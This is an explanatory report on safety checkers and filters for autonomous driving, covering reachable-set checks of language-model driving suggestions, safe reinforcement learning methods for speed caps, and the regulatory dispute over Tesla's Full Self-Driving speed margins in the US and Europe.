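*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies the method to a language model, which isn't reliable enough to drive unchecked. The software describes the traffic in words to the model (GPT-4o in the main tests), which replies with three ranked actions, such as "accelerate, move to the right lane". The software translates each action into temporal logic and adds formal traffic rules. It then computes the car's own reachable set, keeping only states that fit the action and the rules and avoid other road users. If this set becomes empty, the car can't carry out that action safely, and the software tries the next one. If all three fail, the car brakes.

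In one example, a user told the car to "drive faster" as it approached a junction. The model's first two suggestions involved moving right, and both led to an empty set. The third, slowing down in the same lane, passed. When the researchers added the traffic rules, the third suggestion also failed, because the car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly. The fail-safe trajectory then brought the car to a stop.

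The researchers compared SanDRA with DiLu, an earlier driving system based on a language model, in 30 simulated runs on each of three highways. These are the results for the highway where DiLu did worst:

| | DiLu | SanDRA without traffic rules | SanDRA with traffic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a collision | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Time at a safe distance | 64% | 71% | 92% |
| Time without unjustified hard braking | 78% | 48% | 80% |
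| Distance in completed runs | 94.8 m | 88.6 m | 70.1 m |
| Time in fail-safe braking | – | 7.4% | 26.9% |

The compliance figures are shares of the time driven before any crash. Speeding doesn't appear in the table because none of the systems exceeded the limit.

The first column can't isolate what the check contributes, because DiLu differs from SanDRA in other ways too. A fairer comparison is with a version of SanDRA that used the same language model but tested actions against the most likely forecast, without traffic rules. It crashed in 8 of the 30 runs. Replacing the forecasts with full reachable sets eliminated the crashes and reduced the distance driven by only about 5%. Adding the traffic rules then reduced the distance driven by another 21%. Collisions in these tests stayed at zero, but the car kept a safe distance for much longer.

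The 21% figure probably overstates the loss on a real journey. Each run lasted only 6 seconds, and the simulator often started the car too close to the one in front, so it had to brake first. On a longer drive, the car would need to open a gap only once, unless other drivers kept moving into it.

The check adds almost no delay compared with the model driving the car. It took an average of 0.033 seconds, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to answer, during which a car at 65 mph travels about 160 m. A much smaller model running locally answered in 0.67 seconds.

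### A guard on the pedals and steering

A checker can also work on the final commands. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attached five fixed rules to a trained end-to-end driver called TFv6, without retraining it. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering too sharply at speed. Each sets a limit on acceleration or steering, and the guard then picks the permitted command closest to the one that the network proposed:

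minimise ½‖x − x₀‖², with x within the limits

Here x₀ is the network's command and x is the command the car carries out. If x₀ is already within the limits, the car carries it out unchanged.

For a red light, the limit is √(2 × deceleration × d), the highest speed from which the car can still stop in the remaining distance d. If the stop line is 12 m away and the car brakes at 4 m/s², the limit is 9.8 m/s. A car travelling at 12 m/s exceeds it, so the guard brakes even if the network's output calls for more throttle.

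Because the researchers ran the same driver with and without the guard, this is a cleaner test than the comparison with DiLu. They used 100 pairs of simulated routes, each with a staged hazard. One route in each pair had familiar objects and layouts, and the other had unfamiliar ones. On the unfamiliar routes, the results were:

| Share of routes | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
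| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |
| Completed successfully | 70.7% | 81.3% |

The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects, but it caused delays, and the share of routes that ran out of time rose by 5–8 percentage points. The benchmark's overall driving score, which penalises both crashes and stalled routes, rose only from 79.5 to 80.0 because the two effects almost cancelled out.

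On the familiar routes, where the driver was already good, successful trips fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. On a second benchmark, the guard reduced success from 99.0% to 94.8%, making failed routes about five times as common. This result gets little attention in the paper. Most real driving is familiar, so a guard like this would cause delays far more often than it prevented crashes. It could still be worthwhile, since a crash does much more harm than a delay, but the benchmark can't be used to tell whether it is, because it stages a hazard on every route.

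The guard also lacks the Munich method's proof. It doesn't keep a fail-safe trajectory ready and can't propose a different route. In one test, the planner took the car into the oncoming lane, and the guard stopped it there because no permitted command was left. The simulator counted this as running out of time. On a real road, stopping there could cause the head-on crash the guard is meant to prevent.

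### What companies have put in their cars

Waymo uses both learned planning and a separate check. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's head of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that pure end-to-end systems were "not able to meet our safety bar" at Waymo's scale. Thirumalai's reason was that even the largest models still hallucinate, and a car can't start again after a mistake. Axios points out that the standard Waymo recommends also favours Waymo, which has had the most time to build such checks.

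NVIDIA, which sells driving software to carmakers, describes an end-to-end network that does the main driving and a "parallel classical safety stack" that adds redundancy and guardrails. The software debuted in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* reports the same arrangement for a version of the S-Class intended for future robotaxi services.

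These descriptions don't show how many crashes the checks prevent. That would take a comparison like the one Patiño Idarraga and colleagues made, or at least a count of interventions with the reasons for them, as in Pek's study.

### When the driver and the checker make the same mistake

A checker computes reachable sets only for road users that the car's perception software has detected. If the software misses a cyclist, a trajectory straight through the cyclist's position passes the check.

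Suppose a driver and a checker each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If their mistakes are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. If they use the same perception, both miss it once in 10,000, and the checker adds no protection against this kind of error. If just 1% of the driver's misses have a cause that also makes the checker miss the obstacle, such as glare or fog, both miss it about once in a million, a hundred times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

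In real systems, the checker shares a lot with the system it checks. In the BMW tests, the checker used the car's only model of its surroundings. In the design by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues, the guard takes object detections, the map of the scene and the planned path from the network it is supposed to check. Waymo states that the model that generates its trajectories also produces signals for validating them. A separate validation layer may also have other inputs, but it can be separate software and still depend on the detections of the system it checks.

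Pek's software reduced the problem by widening the reachable sets to allow for measurement errors and by placing imaginary road users at the edge of the sensors' range, 150 m ahead and 100 m to the side. The imaginary road users account for people too far away to detect, but not for someone nearby whom the software has missed.

Using a different kind of sensor data addresses missed objects more directly. The guard on TFv6 treats any solid radar echo on the planned path as an obstacle, regardless of how the network interprets it. In one test, the network mistook a painted wall for open road and accelerated, but the guard braked because the radar had detected something solid. Mobileye applies the same idea by requiring that two independent sensing systems can detect each object.

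Adding an independent detector increases false alarms, because a car that brakes whenever either system reports an obstacle also brakes for the mistakes of both. Requiring the two to agree reduces false alarms, but the car then fails to brake whenever either one misses an obstacle. The guard on TFv6 limits false alarms by ignoring radar echoes away from the planned path. The network plans that path, so the radar check is only partly independent of the network.

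## Restricting a driving policy that is learned

The checkers described so far leave the planner unchanged. Many planners are now learned policies, which are functions (usually neural networks) that turn what the car perceives into what it does. Engineers can restrict such a policy while it learns as well as while it drives, and a restriction during learning changes what the policy learns.

### Why imitation copies speeding

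In imitation learning, engineers give the network a recorded situation, compare its output with what the driver did, and adjust the network to reduce the difference. In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and the training program adjusts it to earn a higher numerical reward. *From Imitation to Exploration* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) started with imitation because it took 5–6 hours, whereas reinforcement learning can take about a week even on fairly simple tasks.

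Engineers can train a network to imitate human drivers by minimizing the distance between its next waypoint and the driver's, plus a term for direction. The faster a car is going, the farther ahead its next waypoint is. Suppose 70% of the recorded drivers on a 65 mph road do 80 and the rest do 65. The average distance is then smallest if the network also does 80, because slowing down would move its waypoint closer to those of 30% of the drivers but farther from those of the other 70%. If engineers square the distances, the average is smallest at the drivers' mean speed, 75.5 mph. Neither formula includes the speed limit. Adding the speed limit sign to the network's input doesn't help, because the drivers doing 80 passed the same sign.

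On the city streets in the Waymo study, fewer than half of drivers were speeding, so a network that drove at the median speed would keep to the limit. A network trained by imitation is therefore most likely to speed on fast freeways, where most people do. No published study seems to have measured how often this happens.

Reinforcement learning teaches only the rules that affect the reward, rather than copying human habits. In the second stage of training, Li and colleagues rewarded increases in speed only up to a set maximum, so the policy gained nothing by going faster. They didn't specifically penalise running red lights, and the finished policy ran 1.76 per kilometre in simulation. Four systems trained by imitation ran only 0.04–0.08 per kilometre, presumably because the drivers they copied usually stopped.

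### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, classify the methods that guarantee safety during both training and use by how they change the policy's actions:

- Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses.
- Replacement swaps a forbidden choice for some permitted action, such as braking or one picked at random.
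- Projection swaps it for the permitted action closest to the original choice.

Suppose a policy chooses among four accelerations with the probabilities in the second column, and a speed cap currently forbids the highest one.

| Acceleration | Policy alone | Masking | Replacement by braking | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 m/s² | 20% | 40% | 20% | 70% |
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 20% |
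| −1 m/s² | 10% | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Masking divides the remaining probabilities by their total, 0.5, which gives an average acceleration of 0.2 m/s², compared with 0.6 under projection. Replacement by braking gives −0.4, so the car slows down on average because it brakes whenever the policy selects too much acceleration. That might suit a drone about to hit a wall, but it is an odd response to a car exceeding a speed limit.

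Masking also takes more computation than replacement, because it has to test every action, while replacement needs only one action that is certain to be permitted. Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, which is easy to define for accelerations but not for choices such as turning left or changing lanes.

Masking is harder when the policy can choose any number in a range. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the whole range to fit its permitted part, but their version requires both ranges to have the same midpoint. For example, a car might be able to brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 2. If a speed limit lowers the maximum acceleration to 1, the maximum braking has to fall to 7 to keep the midpoint at −3, which weakens the car's emergency braking. Engineers could avoid this when the action is a single number, but Krasowski and colleagues knew of no efficient general method for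 more complicated sets of permitted actions.

### A speed cap as a control barrier function

One common way to set up a projection is with a control barrier function, h, which measures how far the car is from breaking a rule. It is positive while the car complies and negative once it doesn't. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, give the standard condition:

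(rate of change of h) + α × h ≥ 0

This lets h fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly as it approaches zero. For a speed cap, h = limit − v. Accelerating reduces h at the same rate as it increases v, so the condition becomes

acceleration ≤ α × (limit − v)

Suppose the limit is 30 m/s (67 mph) and α is 0.5. At 28 m/s, the car may accelerate at no more than 0.5 × 2 = 1 m/s². If the policy outputs 2 m/s², the filter reduces it to 1 m/s², the closest permitted value. An output of 0.5 m/s², or any braking, passes unchanged. At 32 m/s, the maximum acceleration is 0.5 × (−2) = −1 m/s², so the car must brake at 1 m/s² or harder.

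If the policy continuously outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s² starting at 28 m/s, the car reaches 29.3 m/s after two seconds and 29.9 m/s after six, but never exceeds the limit of 30 m/s. A car that starts at 32 m/s slows to the limit just as gradually.

Choosing α involves a trade-off. With α at 0.1, the car could accelerate at only 0.2 m/s² from 28 m/s and would approach the limit slowly. With α at 2, it could accelerate at 2 m/s² until it reached 29 m/s. But if the limit then dropped to 20 m/s while the car was travelling at 30 m/s, the formula would require braking at 20 m/s², which no ordinary car can do. Even an α of 0.5 would require braking at 5 m/s². The software must therefore receive a lower limit before the car reaches the sign.

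Distance is harder to handle because acceleration changes it only through speed, so the filter needs a second condition of the same form. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has 40 m to stop. With both constants at 0.5, the filter requires braking at 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage, although steady braking at 5 m/s² would be enough. When Gadipudi and colleagues control acceleration, they replace the hard constraints with soft ones, which the filter can relax for a penalty, so that it always has a solution.

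### Penalties and limits on the average

During training, engineers can impose a soft constraint by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) gave their simulated car 10 points per step for driving at up to 25 km/h and took away 2 points for each km/h above that. The policy has to try speeding before it can learn from the penalty, and it may still speed in situations that training didn't cover.

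Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a budget:

maximise the average total reward, subject to average total violation ≤ d

This is easier to interpret than a penalty weight, because d is in units such as seconds of speeding per trip. But d limits only the average. If d is 6 seconds, the policy can make 99 trips without speeding and then speed for ten minutes on the next one. At most one trip in a hundred can include ten minutes or more of speeding, but a pedestrian who meets the car on such a trip is still at risk.

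Training also rewards the policy for using the budget where it gains the most. If the violation is the number of seconds above the limit, driving at 80 mph for six seconds in a 65 mph zone uses as much of the budget as driving at 66 mph for six seconds, but the car gets 40 m further than it would at the limit, instead of less than 3 m. Counting how far the speed exceeds the limit, as well as for how long, would remove this incentive, but the limit would still apply only on average.

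Penalties and budgets have the advantage of not requiring a model of how the vehicle or its surroundings behave, as Krasowski and colleagues point out. They suit goals such as a comfortable ride, where an occasional jolt is acceptable. This advantage matters very little for a speed cap, because the effect of acceleration on speed is simple enough for software to enforce the cap at every step.

### A benchmark with a pendulum and a drone

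Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection with unrestricted learning on two simulated balancing tasks. One was to keep a pendulum upright and the other was to hold a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) steady despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms and trained each combination ten times. These are the drone's average scores after training with three of the algorithms, where a score closer to zero is better:

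| Learning algorithm | Unrestricted | Replacement (random) | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, list of actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.90 | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

Each method comes first or nearly first in at least one row, but projection does well only in the first row. Replacement had the highest average score across the five algorithms. Every restricted policy was safe throughout. With continuous actions, the unrestricted policies ended training with violation rates of 94–96%. Unrestricted PPO with a list of actions ended with no violations, which explains why restricting it brought no improvement.

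The restricted policies also scored better than the unrestricted ones early in training and learned about as fast or faster. Projection usually intervened more often than replacement. With TD3, projection changed 26% of the drone's actions and replacement changed 12%. Subtracting a small penalty for each intervention helped. When PPO chose from a list, the penalty reduced projection's intervention rate from 46% to 2% and improved its score from −0.34 to −0.24.

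These tasks suit restriction unusually well because achieving the goal also satisfies the safety rule. A drone that hovers in the right place is both successful and safe, so the filter pushes the policy towards its goal. A speed cap, by contrast, makes it harder for a vehicle to arrive early. On the pendulum, the easier task, nearly every method scored about the same as unrestricted learning.

The driving studies that Krasowski and colleagues cite give mixed results on whether masking or projection works better. Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found that policies learned adaptive cruise control slightly faster with masking than with projection. In a 2022 study by Xiao Wang, a masked policy reached its goal less often than a projected one, perhaps because it had only three actions available.

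### Fewer steering choices in a driving simulator

Delavari and colleagues tested whether fewer choices make driving easier to learn. They trained policies for 4 million steps in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. With the full choice, a policy picked one of 11 steering positions and one of two throttle settings at each step, which makes 22 combinations. They reduced the choice in several ways:

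- Dynamic masking allowed only steering positions within two steps of the current one.
- Relative steering had the policy choose a change of up to two steps left or right.
- A fixed reduction always allowed the same five positions, centred on straight ahead.

They recorded how long each version took to reach 60% of the highest reward any version achieved, then tested it five times on each of 11 routes. The totals in the last column follow from their success rates for each type of route.

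| Version | Steps to reach the target reward | Test drives completed, out of 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Full choice | 1.88 million | 35 |
| Dynamic masking | 2.75 million | 35 |
| Relative steering | 1.02 million | 43 |
| Five fixed positions | 1.41 million | 35 |

A policy using relative steering learned almost twice as fast as one with the full set of options, and it completed more drives. A policy with dynamic masking could make very similar movements but took 46% longer than the one with the full set. How engineers present the options to a policy can therefore matter as much as how many they remove.

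The success figures are less reliable than they look because the policies always took their most probable action in the tests, so repeated drives on one route mostly ended the same way. The eight extra drives are therefore equivalent to about two routes. Relative steering completed only 20 drives when the steering range was twice as wide. Two versions with three fixed steering positions performed so poorly in training that the researchers didn't test them on the routes.

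None of these versions restricted speed or enforced traffic law. Delavari and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Guo and colleagues that did both, using masks to enforce speed limits and block illegal turns at junctions without traffic lights. The masked policy had a higher average speed and success rate than the systems it was compared with. This shows that a speed cap doesn't have to make a learned driver slower overall. However, the policy also had a new way of paying attention to nearby vehicles, which may explain much of the improvement.

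### When different requests have the same result

Removing useless or dangerous actions leaves the policy less to explore. But Krasowski and colleagues note that an unrestricted policy sometimes learns more about how its vehicle behaves by doing unsafe things, which harms nobody in a simulator. They also warn that a policy under a very cautious filter might learn to stand at the side of the road forever.

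Projection can turn different requests into the same action. In the speed-cap example, requests for 2, 3 and 10 m/s² at 28 m/s all produce 1 m/s². The car moves identically and earns the same reward, so nothing in training favours 2 over 10. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the square of the correction. The penalties for requesting 2, 3 and 10 m/s² are then 1, 4 and 81 units.

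They also compared two ways of training with a filter. The first treats the filter as part of the outside world, so the policy learns about it only from results. The second treats it as part of the policy, and the training program calculates how a change in the request would change the filter's output. This should give the policy more information, but the output is the same for every request above 1 m/s², so learning can stall. With the TD3 algorithm, the first method often did better until the researchers added penalties. The second then matched or beat it, but took 3–12 times as long to run.

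Penalties can hurt performance when the best action is at the limit of what the filter permits. In a navigation task where the shortest route passed close to obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered one algorithm's scores, though the same remedies clearly helped it in a balancing task. Driving under a speed cap is more like the navigation task, because the quickest legal trip is driven exactly at the limit. If the speeds the policy requests vary randomly, some will exceed the limit and be penalized, so the policy may learn to drive a little slower than the law allows.

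### Removing the filter after training

A policy can also come to depend on its filter. Gadipudi and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach their goals without hitting each other or obstacles. They used a standard algorithm and a filter that corrected dangerous actions, and the robots had no collisions during training. When the researchers removed the filter, the robots collided in 98% of episodes. The algorithm had overvalued dangerous actions because the filter had always corrected them. The filter had also prevented near-collisions, so the policy had almost no practice in handling them.

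To remedy this, the researchers trained the policy only on the actions that the robots carried out, and had it copy the filter's corrections in artificial near-collisions. Policies that sensed only their immediate surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter. Policies with information about the whole scene still collided in up to 8.3% of episodes in the hardest settings.

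Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small errors don't build up. If the policy never violates the filter's condition by more than ν, then h never falls below −ν/α. With the speed cap, a policy that accelerates at up to 0.1 m/s² more than the filter allows can exceed the limit by at most 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 m/s, or about half a mile per hour. This result requires the bound on the errors to hold everywhere the car goes, which is hard to guarantee for a neural network on public roads.

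The reason for removing the robots' filter hardly applies to a speed filter in a car. With 20 robots, the robots' filter needs data from all of them and takes 16.9 milliseconds per step, while the policy takes 0.6 milliseconds per robot. A speed filter needs one subtraction, one multiplication and no data from other vehicles.

### Adding a filter only in use

Engineers can also train a policy without restrictions and add the filter afterwards, as Patiño Idarraga and colleagues did with their guard. But the filter can then put the vehicle into situations that were absent from the policy's training. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) found that this made robots worse at tasks they had learned from demonstrations. With their filter, which keeps the robot on the path the policy planned, task success was up to 68% higher than with methods such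 as control barrier functions.

A speed cap doesn't change the car's path, so it should cause fewer problems than a filter that makes the car swerve. But a policy trained on people driving at 80 mph has had little training in driving at 65 while other cars overtake it, so it may handle lane changes badly.

The drop in performance isn't inevitable. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), adding a filter to already trained robot policies raised the share of safe episodes in all eight tests, by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points. The filter predicted the effect of each action with an exact simulator, which a car in traffic doesn't have. To enforce only a speed cap, though, predicting the car's own speed is enough.

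### Keeping the filter in both

If the same filter operates in training and in use, the policy learns under the conditions in which it will drive. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this consistency critical because it lets the policy learn tactics that avoid unnecessary corrections. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that such a policy eventually becomes as good as any policy that obeys the safety rule, provided the filter prevents every violation and restricts the policy no more than necessary. If the filter is too strict, the policy becomes only the best that the filter allows.

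According to this proof, the reward doesn't need a safety term, and *FAITH* (2026) describes a system that leaves it out. Krasowski and colleagues nevertheless found that penalties for interventions often helped, as did Markgraf and colleagues. Their findings don't contradict the proof, which is about where training ends up if it goes on long enough, because real training stops much earlier.

*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) proposes making the filter stricter the less confident the policy is. This might reduce needless braking, but it is the wrong approach for a speed limit, because a policy that has imitated thousands of drivers doing 80 in a 65 mph zone will probably be very confident about doing 80.

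Imitation can't use the same filter throughout, because the human drivers in the recordings drove without one. Engineers could instead edit the recordings, lowering every speed above the limit to the limit. But the edited car would then fall behind its recorded position, and the vehicles around it would no longer react to where it is. A simulator in which other vehicles react to the car avoids this problem. It therefore makes sense to follow imitation with reinforcement learning under the speed cap, and to keep the cap on the road.

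## Margins above the speed limit: what makers build in and regulators accept

A checker or filter enforces whatever limit engineers give it, and that limit doesn't have to be the legal one. Tesla has built several functions that let its cars break traffic law on purpose, within margins the company chose. Regulators in the United States and Europe have accepted some of these margins and pressed Tesla to remove or shrink others.

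### Rolling stops

Many people slow down at a stop sign, see nobody coming and drive on without stopping. In October 2020, Tesla gave a small group of owners a test version of Full Self-Driving that could do the same. Tesla's recall report of January 2022 to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, lists the conditions. The car could roll through a junction only if:

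- the driver had enabled the function in the settings
- every road into the junction had a stop sign
- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph
- the software detected no relevant moving cars nearby
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby
- visibility was good enough
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

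The danger looks small, because a car moving at 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s) that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs only 1.7 m to stop. But continuing at that speed instead of stopping also saves little time. Slowing to a standstill and returning to 5.6 mph, both at 2 m/s², adds 1.25 seconds to the trip, plus however long the car stands still.

NHTSA met Tesla twice that January to discuss the function. According to the recall report, entering such a junction without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. US law can treat an unsafe design choice as a defect even when the software works as intended. Tesla recalled 53,822 cars and disabled the function with a software update sent over the internet. The company knew of no crashes or injuries caused by the function, so the recall was based on the function's design.

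Requiring a full stop still looks justified. The conditions about cars, pedestrians and cyclists depend on what the software has detected, and a full stop gives it another second or so to detect a cyclist it has missed. The stop therefore helps most when the software is wrong, and otherwise delays the car by about a second.

### The 2023 recall and the speed profiles

In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars with the same software. NHTSA was concerned that the cars might enter junctions without stopping at a stop sign, drive straight on from a turn-only lane, or enter on a yellow light without enough caution. The recall also covered the risk that the software might respond too little to changes in the posted speed limit, or fail to account adequately for a driver's decision to exceed it. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall, and the remedy was again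 a software update.

After the update, drivers could still set a maximum speed above the limit. NHTSA had ended the margin at stop signs but left the one for speed, perhaps because drivers can also set ordinary cruise control above the limit.

Tesla removed the maximum speed setting in 2025, in version 14 of its FSD software. According to the Chinese news site ifeng's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), American drivers now choose among five "speed profiles", from the cautious Sloth to the aggressive Mad Max. The profile determines how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. A profile's behaviour can change considerably from one update to the next. Some owners complain that the Standard profile is too fast, while others have found Mad Max driving below the limit.

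Many owners want the old setting back, and a wrong speed is a common reason they take over from the software. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, all but ruled out its return in August 2026 and called such a setting an "anti pattern", a programmer's term for a bad solution that looks like a good one. Tesla wants the software to learn each driver's preferences instead. The driver still has to pay any speeding tickets.

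### The Dutch approval

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them later. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle or system before it goes on sale, so the argument about Tesla's speed margins came much earlier in the product's life there.

On 10 April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for use in the Netherlands under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. That article covers new technology that doesn't meet the existing rules, and requires the manufacturer to show that it is at least as safe as those rules require. Other member states may recognise such an approval on their own roads, but it becomes valid across the EU only if a committee of member states votes for it.

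The European version had two functions that could take the car above the limit. One was a speed offset of up to 50%, which the driver set. The other, Contextual Max Speed, let the software raise its own maximum to suit the surrounding traffic. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, said this function was for places where the detected limit is uncertain or wrong. It added that on Finnish motorways the offset could not take the car above the national maximum of 120 km/h.

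In *Article 39*, its safety case for European regulators, Tesla asks for five exemptions from the UN regulation on driver assistance. The fifth would let the software drive at a speed appropriate to the traffic "even when this exceeds the detected speed limit". None of the five mentions the driver-set offset, presumably because Tesla thought the regulation already allowed it.

### Tesla's reasons for a margin

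Tesla's most practical reason for the offset is that the software sometimes gets the limit wrong. If it reads 50 km/h on an 80 km/h road, the car will drive far too slowly unless it can exceed the limit it has read. Traficom reports that regulators accepted this justification. Tesla also told them that a car keeping strictly to the limit could disrupt faster traffic, the argument examined earlier for American freeways.

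Tesla provides some evidence of misread limits. In tests on fixed routes in six European cities, the safety driver had to intervene at 68 of 3,539 digital speed signs, about 2%. But software can also read a limit as too high, and an offset then adds to the error. A car that reads 80 on a 50 km/h street would be allowed to drive at 120 with a 50% offset. If the limit is read too low, the driver can press the accelerator, as in any car.

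For Contextual Max Speed, Tesla analysed 708 randomly chosen moments from its European test cars. In all of them, the software had raised its own maximum, the car was exceeding the detected limit, and at least one other vehicle was travelling the same way nearby. Excluding slow traffic left 680 moments. The car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding vehicles in 98% of them, and in none of them was it going faster than the fastest vehicle.

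This is good evidence that the function follows traffic without leading it, as Tesla designed it to, but weak evidence that it is safe. Tesla concludes that the function corrects for wrongly detected limits, but the study compares the car's speed with other cars' speeds, not with the true limit. If the detected limit was right and the other cars were speeding, the car passed the test by speeding too. Tesla cites no other study for this exemption.

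Tesla argues more broadly that because its system is a neural network trained on good human driving, it is "incompatible with traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations". That may be true of rules about how to carry out a manoeuvre, but a simple filter can impose a speed cap on any network, and the offset was itself a numerical limit on a neural network's driving.

### The evidence on overall safety

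Tesla and RDW defend the system as a whole, and their case doesn't depend on speeding. Tesla reports 40–69% fewer major collisions per mile in North America with the system than in Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic braking. It separates the figures by road type, but acknowledges that it can't control for weather, time of day or traffic density. Drivers may switch the system on when driving is easy, which would lower its collision rate without making it safer.

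The European evidence is more limited. Test cars using the system drove about a million miles in Europe without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system. But Tesla's trained test drivers drove nearly two million miles there manually, and the company lists no collisions for them either. Collisions are too rare over these distances to tell whether the system is safer or less safe than a careful professional driver.

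RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs by the authority itself and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. RDW's data experts also reviewed Tesla's statistics, and Tesla has to report on the system every month instead of once a year. RDW argues that the system's continuous, strict monitoring of the driver makes it at least as safe as other driver assistance. By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents".

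That record is encouraging but short. Dutch roads have roughly five deaths per billion kilometres driven, so 24 million km of ordinary driving would produce about 0.1 deaths on average. A system several times as dangerous as a human driver would probably have had no deaths either. RDW's explanation also doesn't define "relevant incident".

*Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a bill of €365,000, according to emails obtained by Reuters. The emails are a reason to look closely at how the approval came about, although companies often haggle over the cost of regulation and Tesla's pressure doesn't prove that RDW gave way. The pressure makes independent publication of the test results more valuable, but RDW says that commercial confidentiality limits what it can publish.

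### The case against the margin

On 30 April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee, asking it to vote against approving Tesla's system unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. The administration argued that systematic speeding by automated systems "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits". Reuters obtained the letter, and Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) describes it. A separate body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts the country's vote, and in June it was still working out its position.

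Denmark and Estonia had already allowed the system by then. An Estonian official acknowledged that speeding was a concern, but said the country had approved the system because the driver remains ultimately responsible. Denmark's road authority also considered the driver responsible for obeying speed limits.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a group that campaigns for safer roads, objected to more than the speed functions. In a June letter to transport ministers, ETSC (2026) asked for evidence from someone other than the manufacturer. It cited independent research that found no safety benefit from this kind of assisted driving beyond the crash-avoidance technology that EU law already requires. It added that Europe has no independent body to investigate crashes involving such systems. ETSC wanted these questions answered before more countries allowed the technology, though it did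 not oppose it in principle.

In September, ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the European Commission and member states to reject both the offset and Contextual Max Speed.

The UN regulation can be read as allowing or forbidding speed offsets, because its duty to follow traffic rules covers only manoeuvres that the system starts. If a car speeds up from 50 to 70 km/h in a 50 zone because of an offset the driver set last week, one could call that the driver's choice or the system's manoeuvre. Contextual Max Speed is easier to classify because the software raises the maximum by itself. Tesla's request for an exemption suggests that the company also thinks the regulation forbids this.

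ETSC had lost a similar argument at UN talks in September 2023, when it asked for driver assistance that enforces the detected limit. Its representative saw no justification for letting drivers set a higher speed. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that collects documents on vehicle rules, a European Commission researcher argued that managing the speed of all vehicles works better than managing the speed of a few. France, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom supported the option that this research favoured. The research supports limits that apply to every car, but it hardly justifies letting one system go 50% over.

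### From 50% to 10%

On 3 November, RDW announced that it had approved changes Tesla had requested. Afonso (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that the changes included a much lower maximum offset. The table shows the effect on a 50 km/h street, assuming the same one-second reaction time and 7 m/s² braking as in the earlier examples. The last column gives the car's speed at the point where a car that started at 50 km/h would have stopped.

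| Offset | Highest speed | Time saved per km | Speed where the 50 km/h car stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 km/h | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 55 km/h | 6.5 s | 28 km/h |
| 50% | 75 km/h | 24 s | 66 km/h |

The smaller margin removes most of the danger, but a pedestrian hit at 28 km/h can still be badly hurt, and passengers save at most six and a half seconds per kilometre. The smaller margin also does little to compensate for misread limits, which is Tesla's most practical reason for having an offset. On an 80 km/h road that the software mistakes for a 50 km/h road, a 50% offset allowed 75 km/h, close to the right speed, but a 10% offset allows only 55 km/h.

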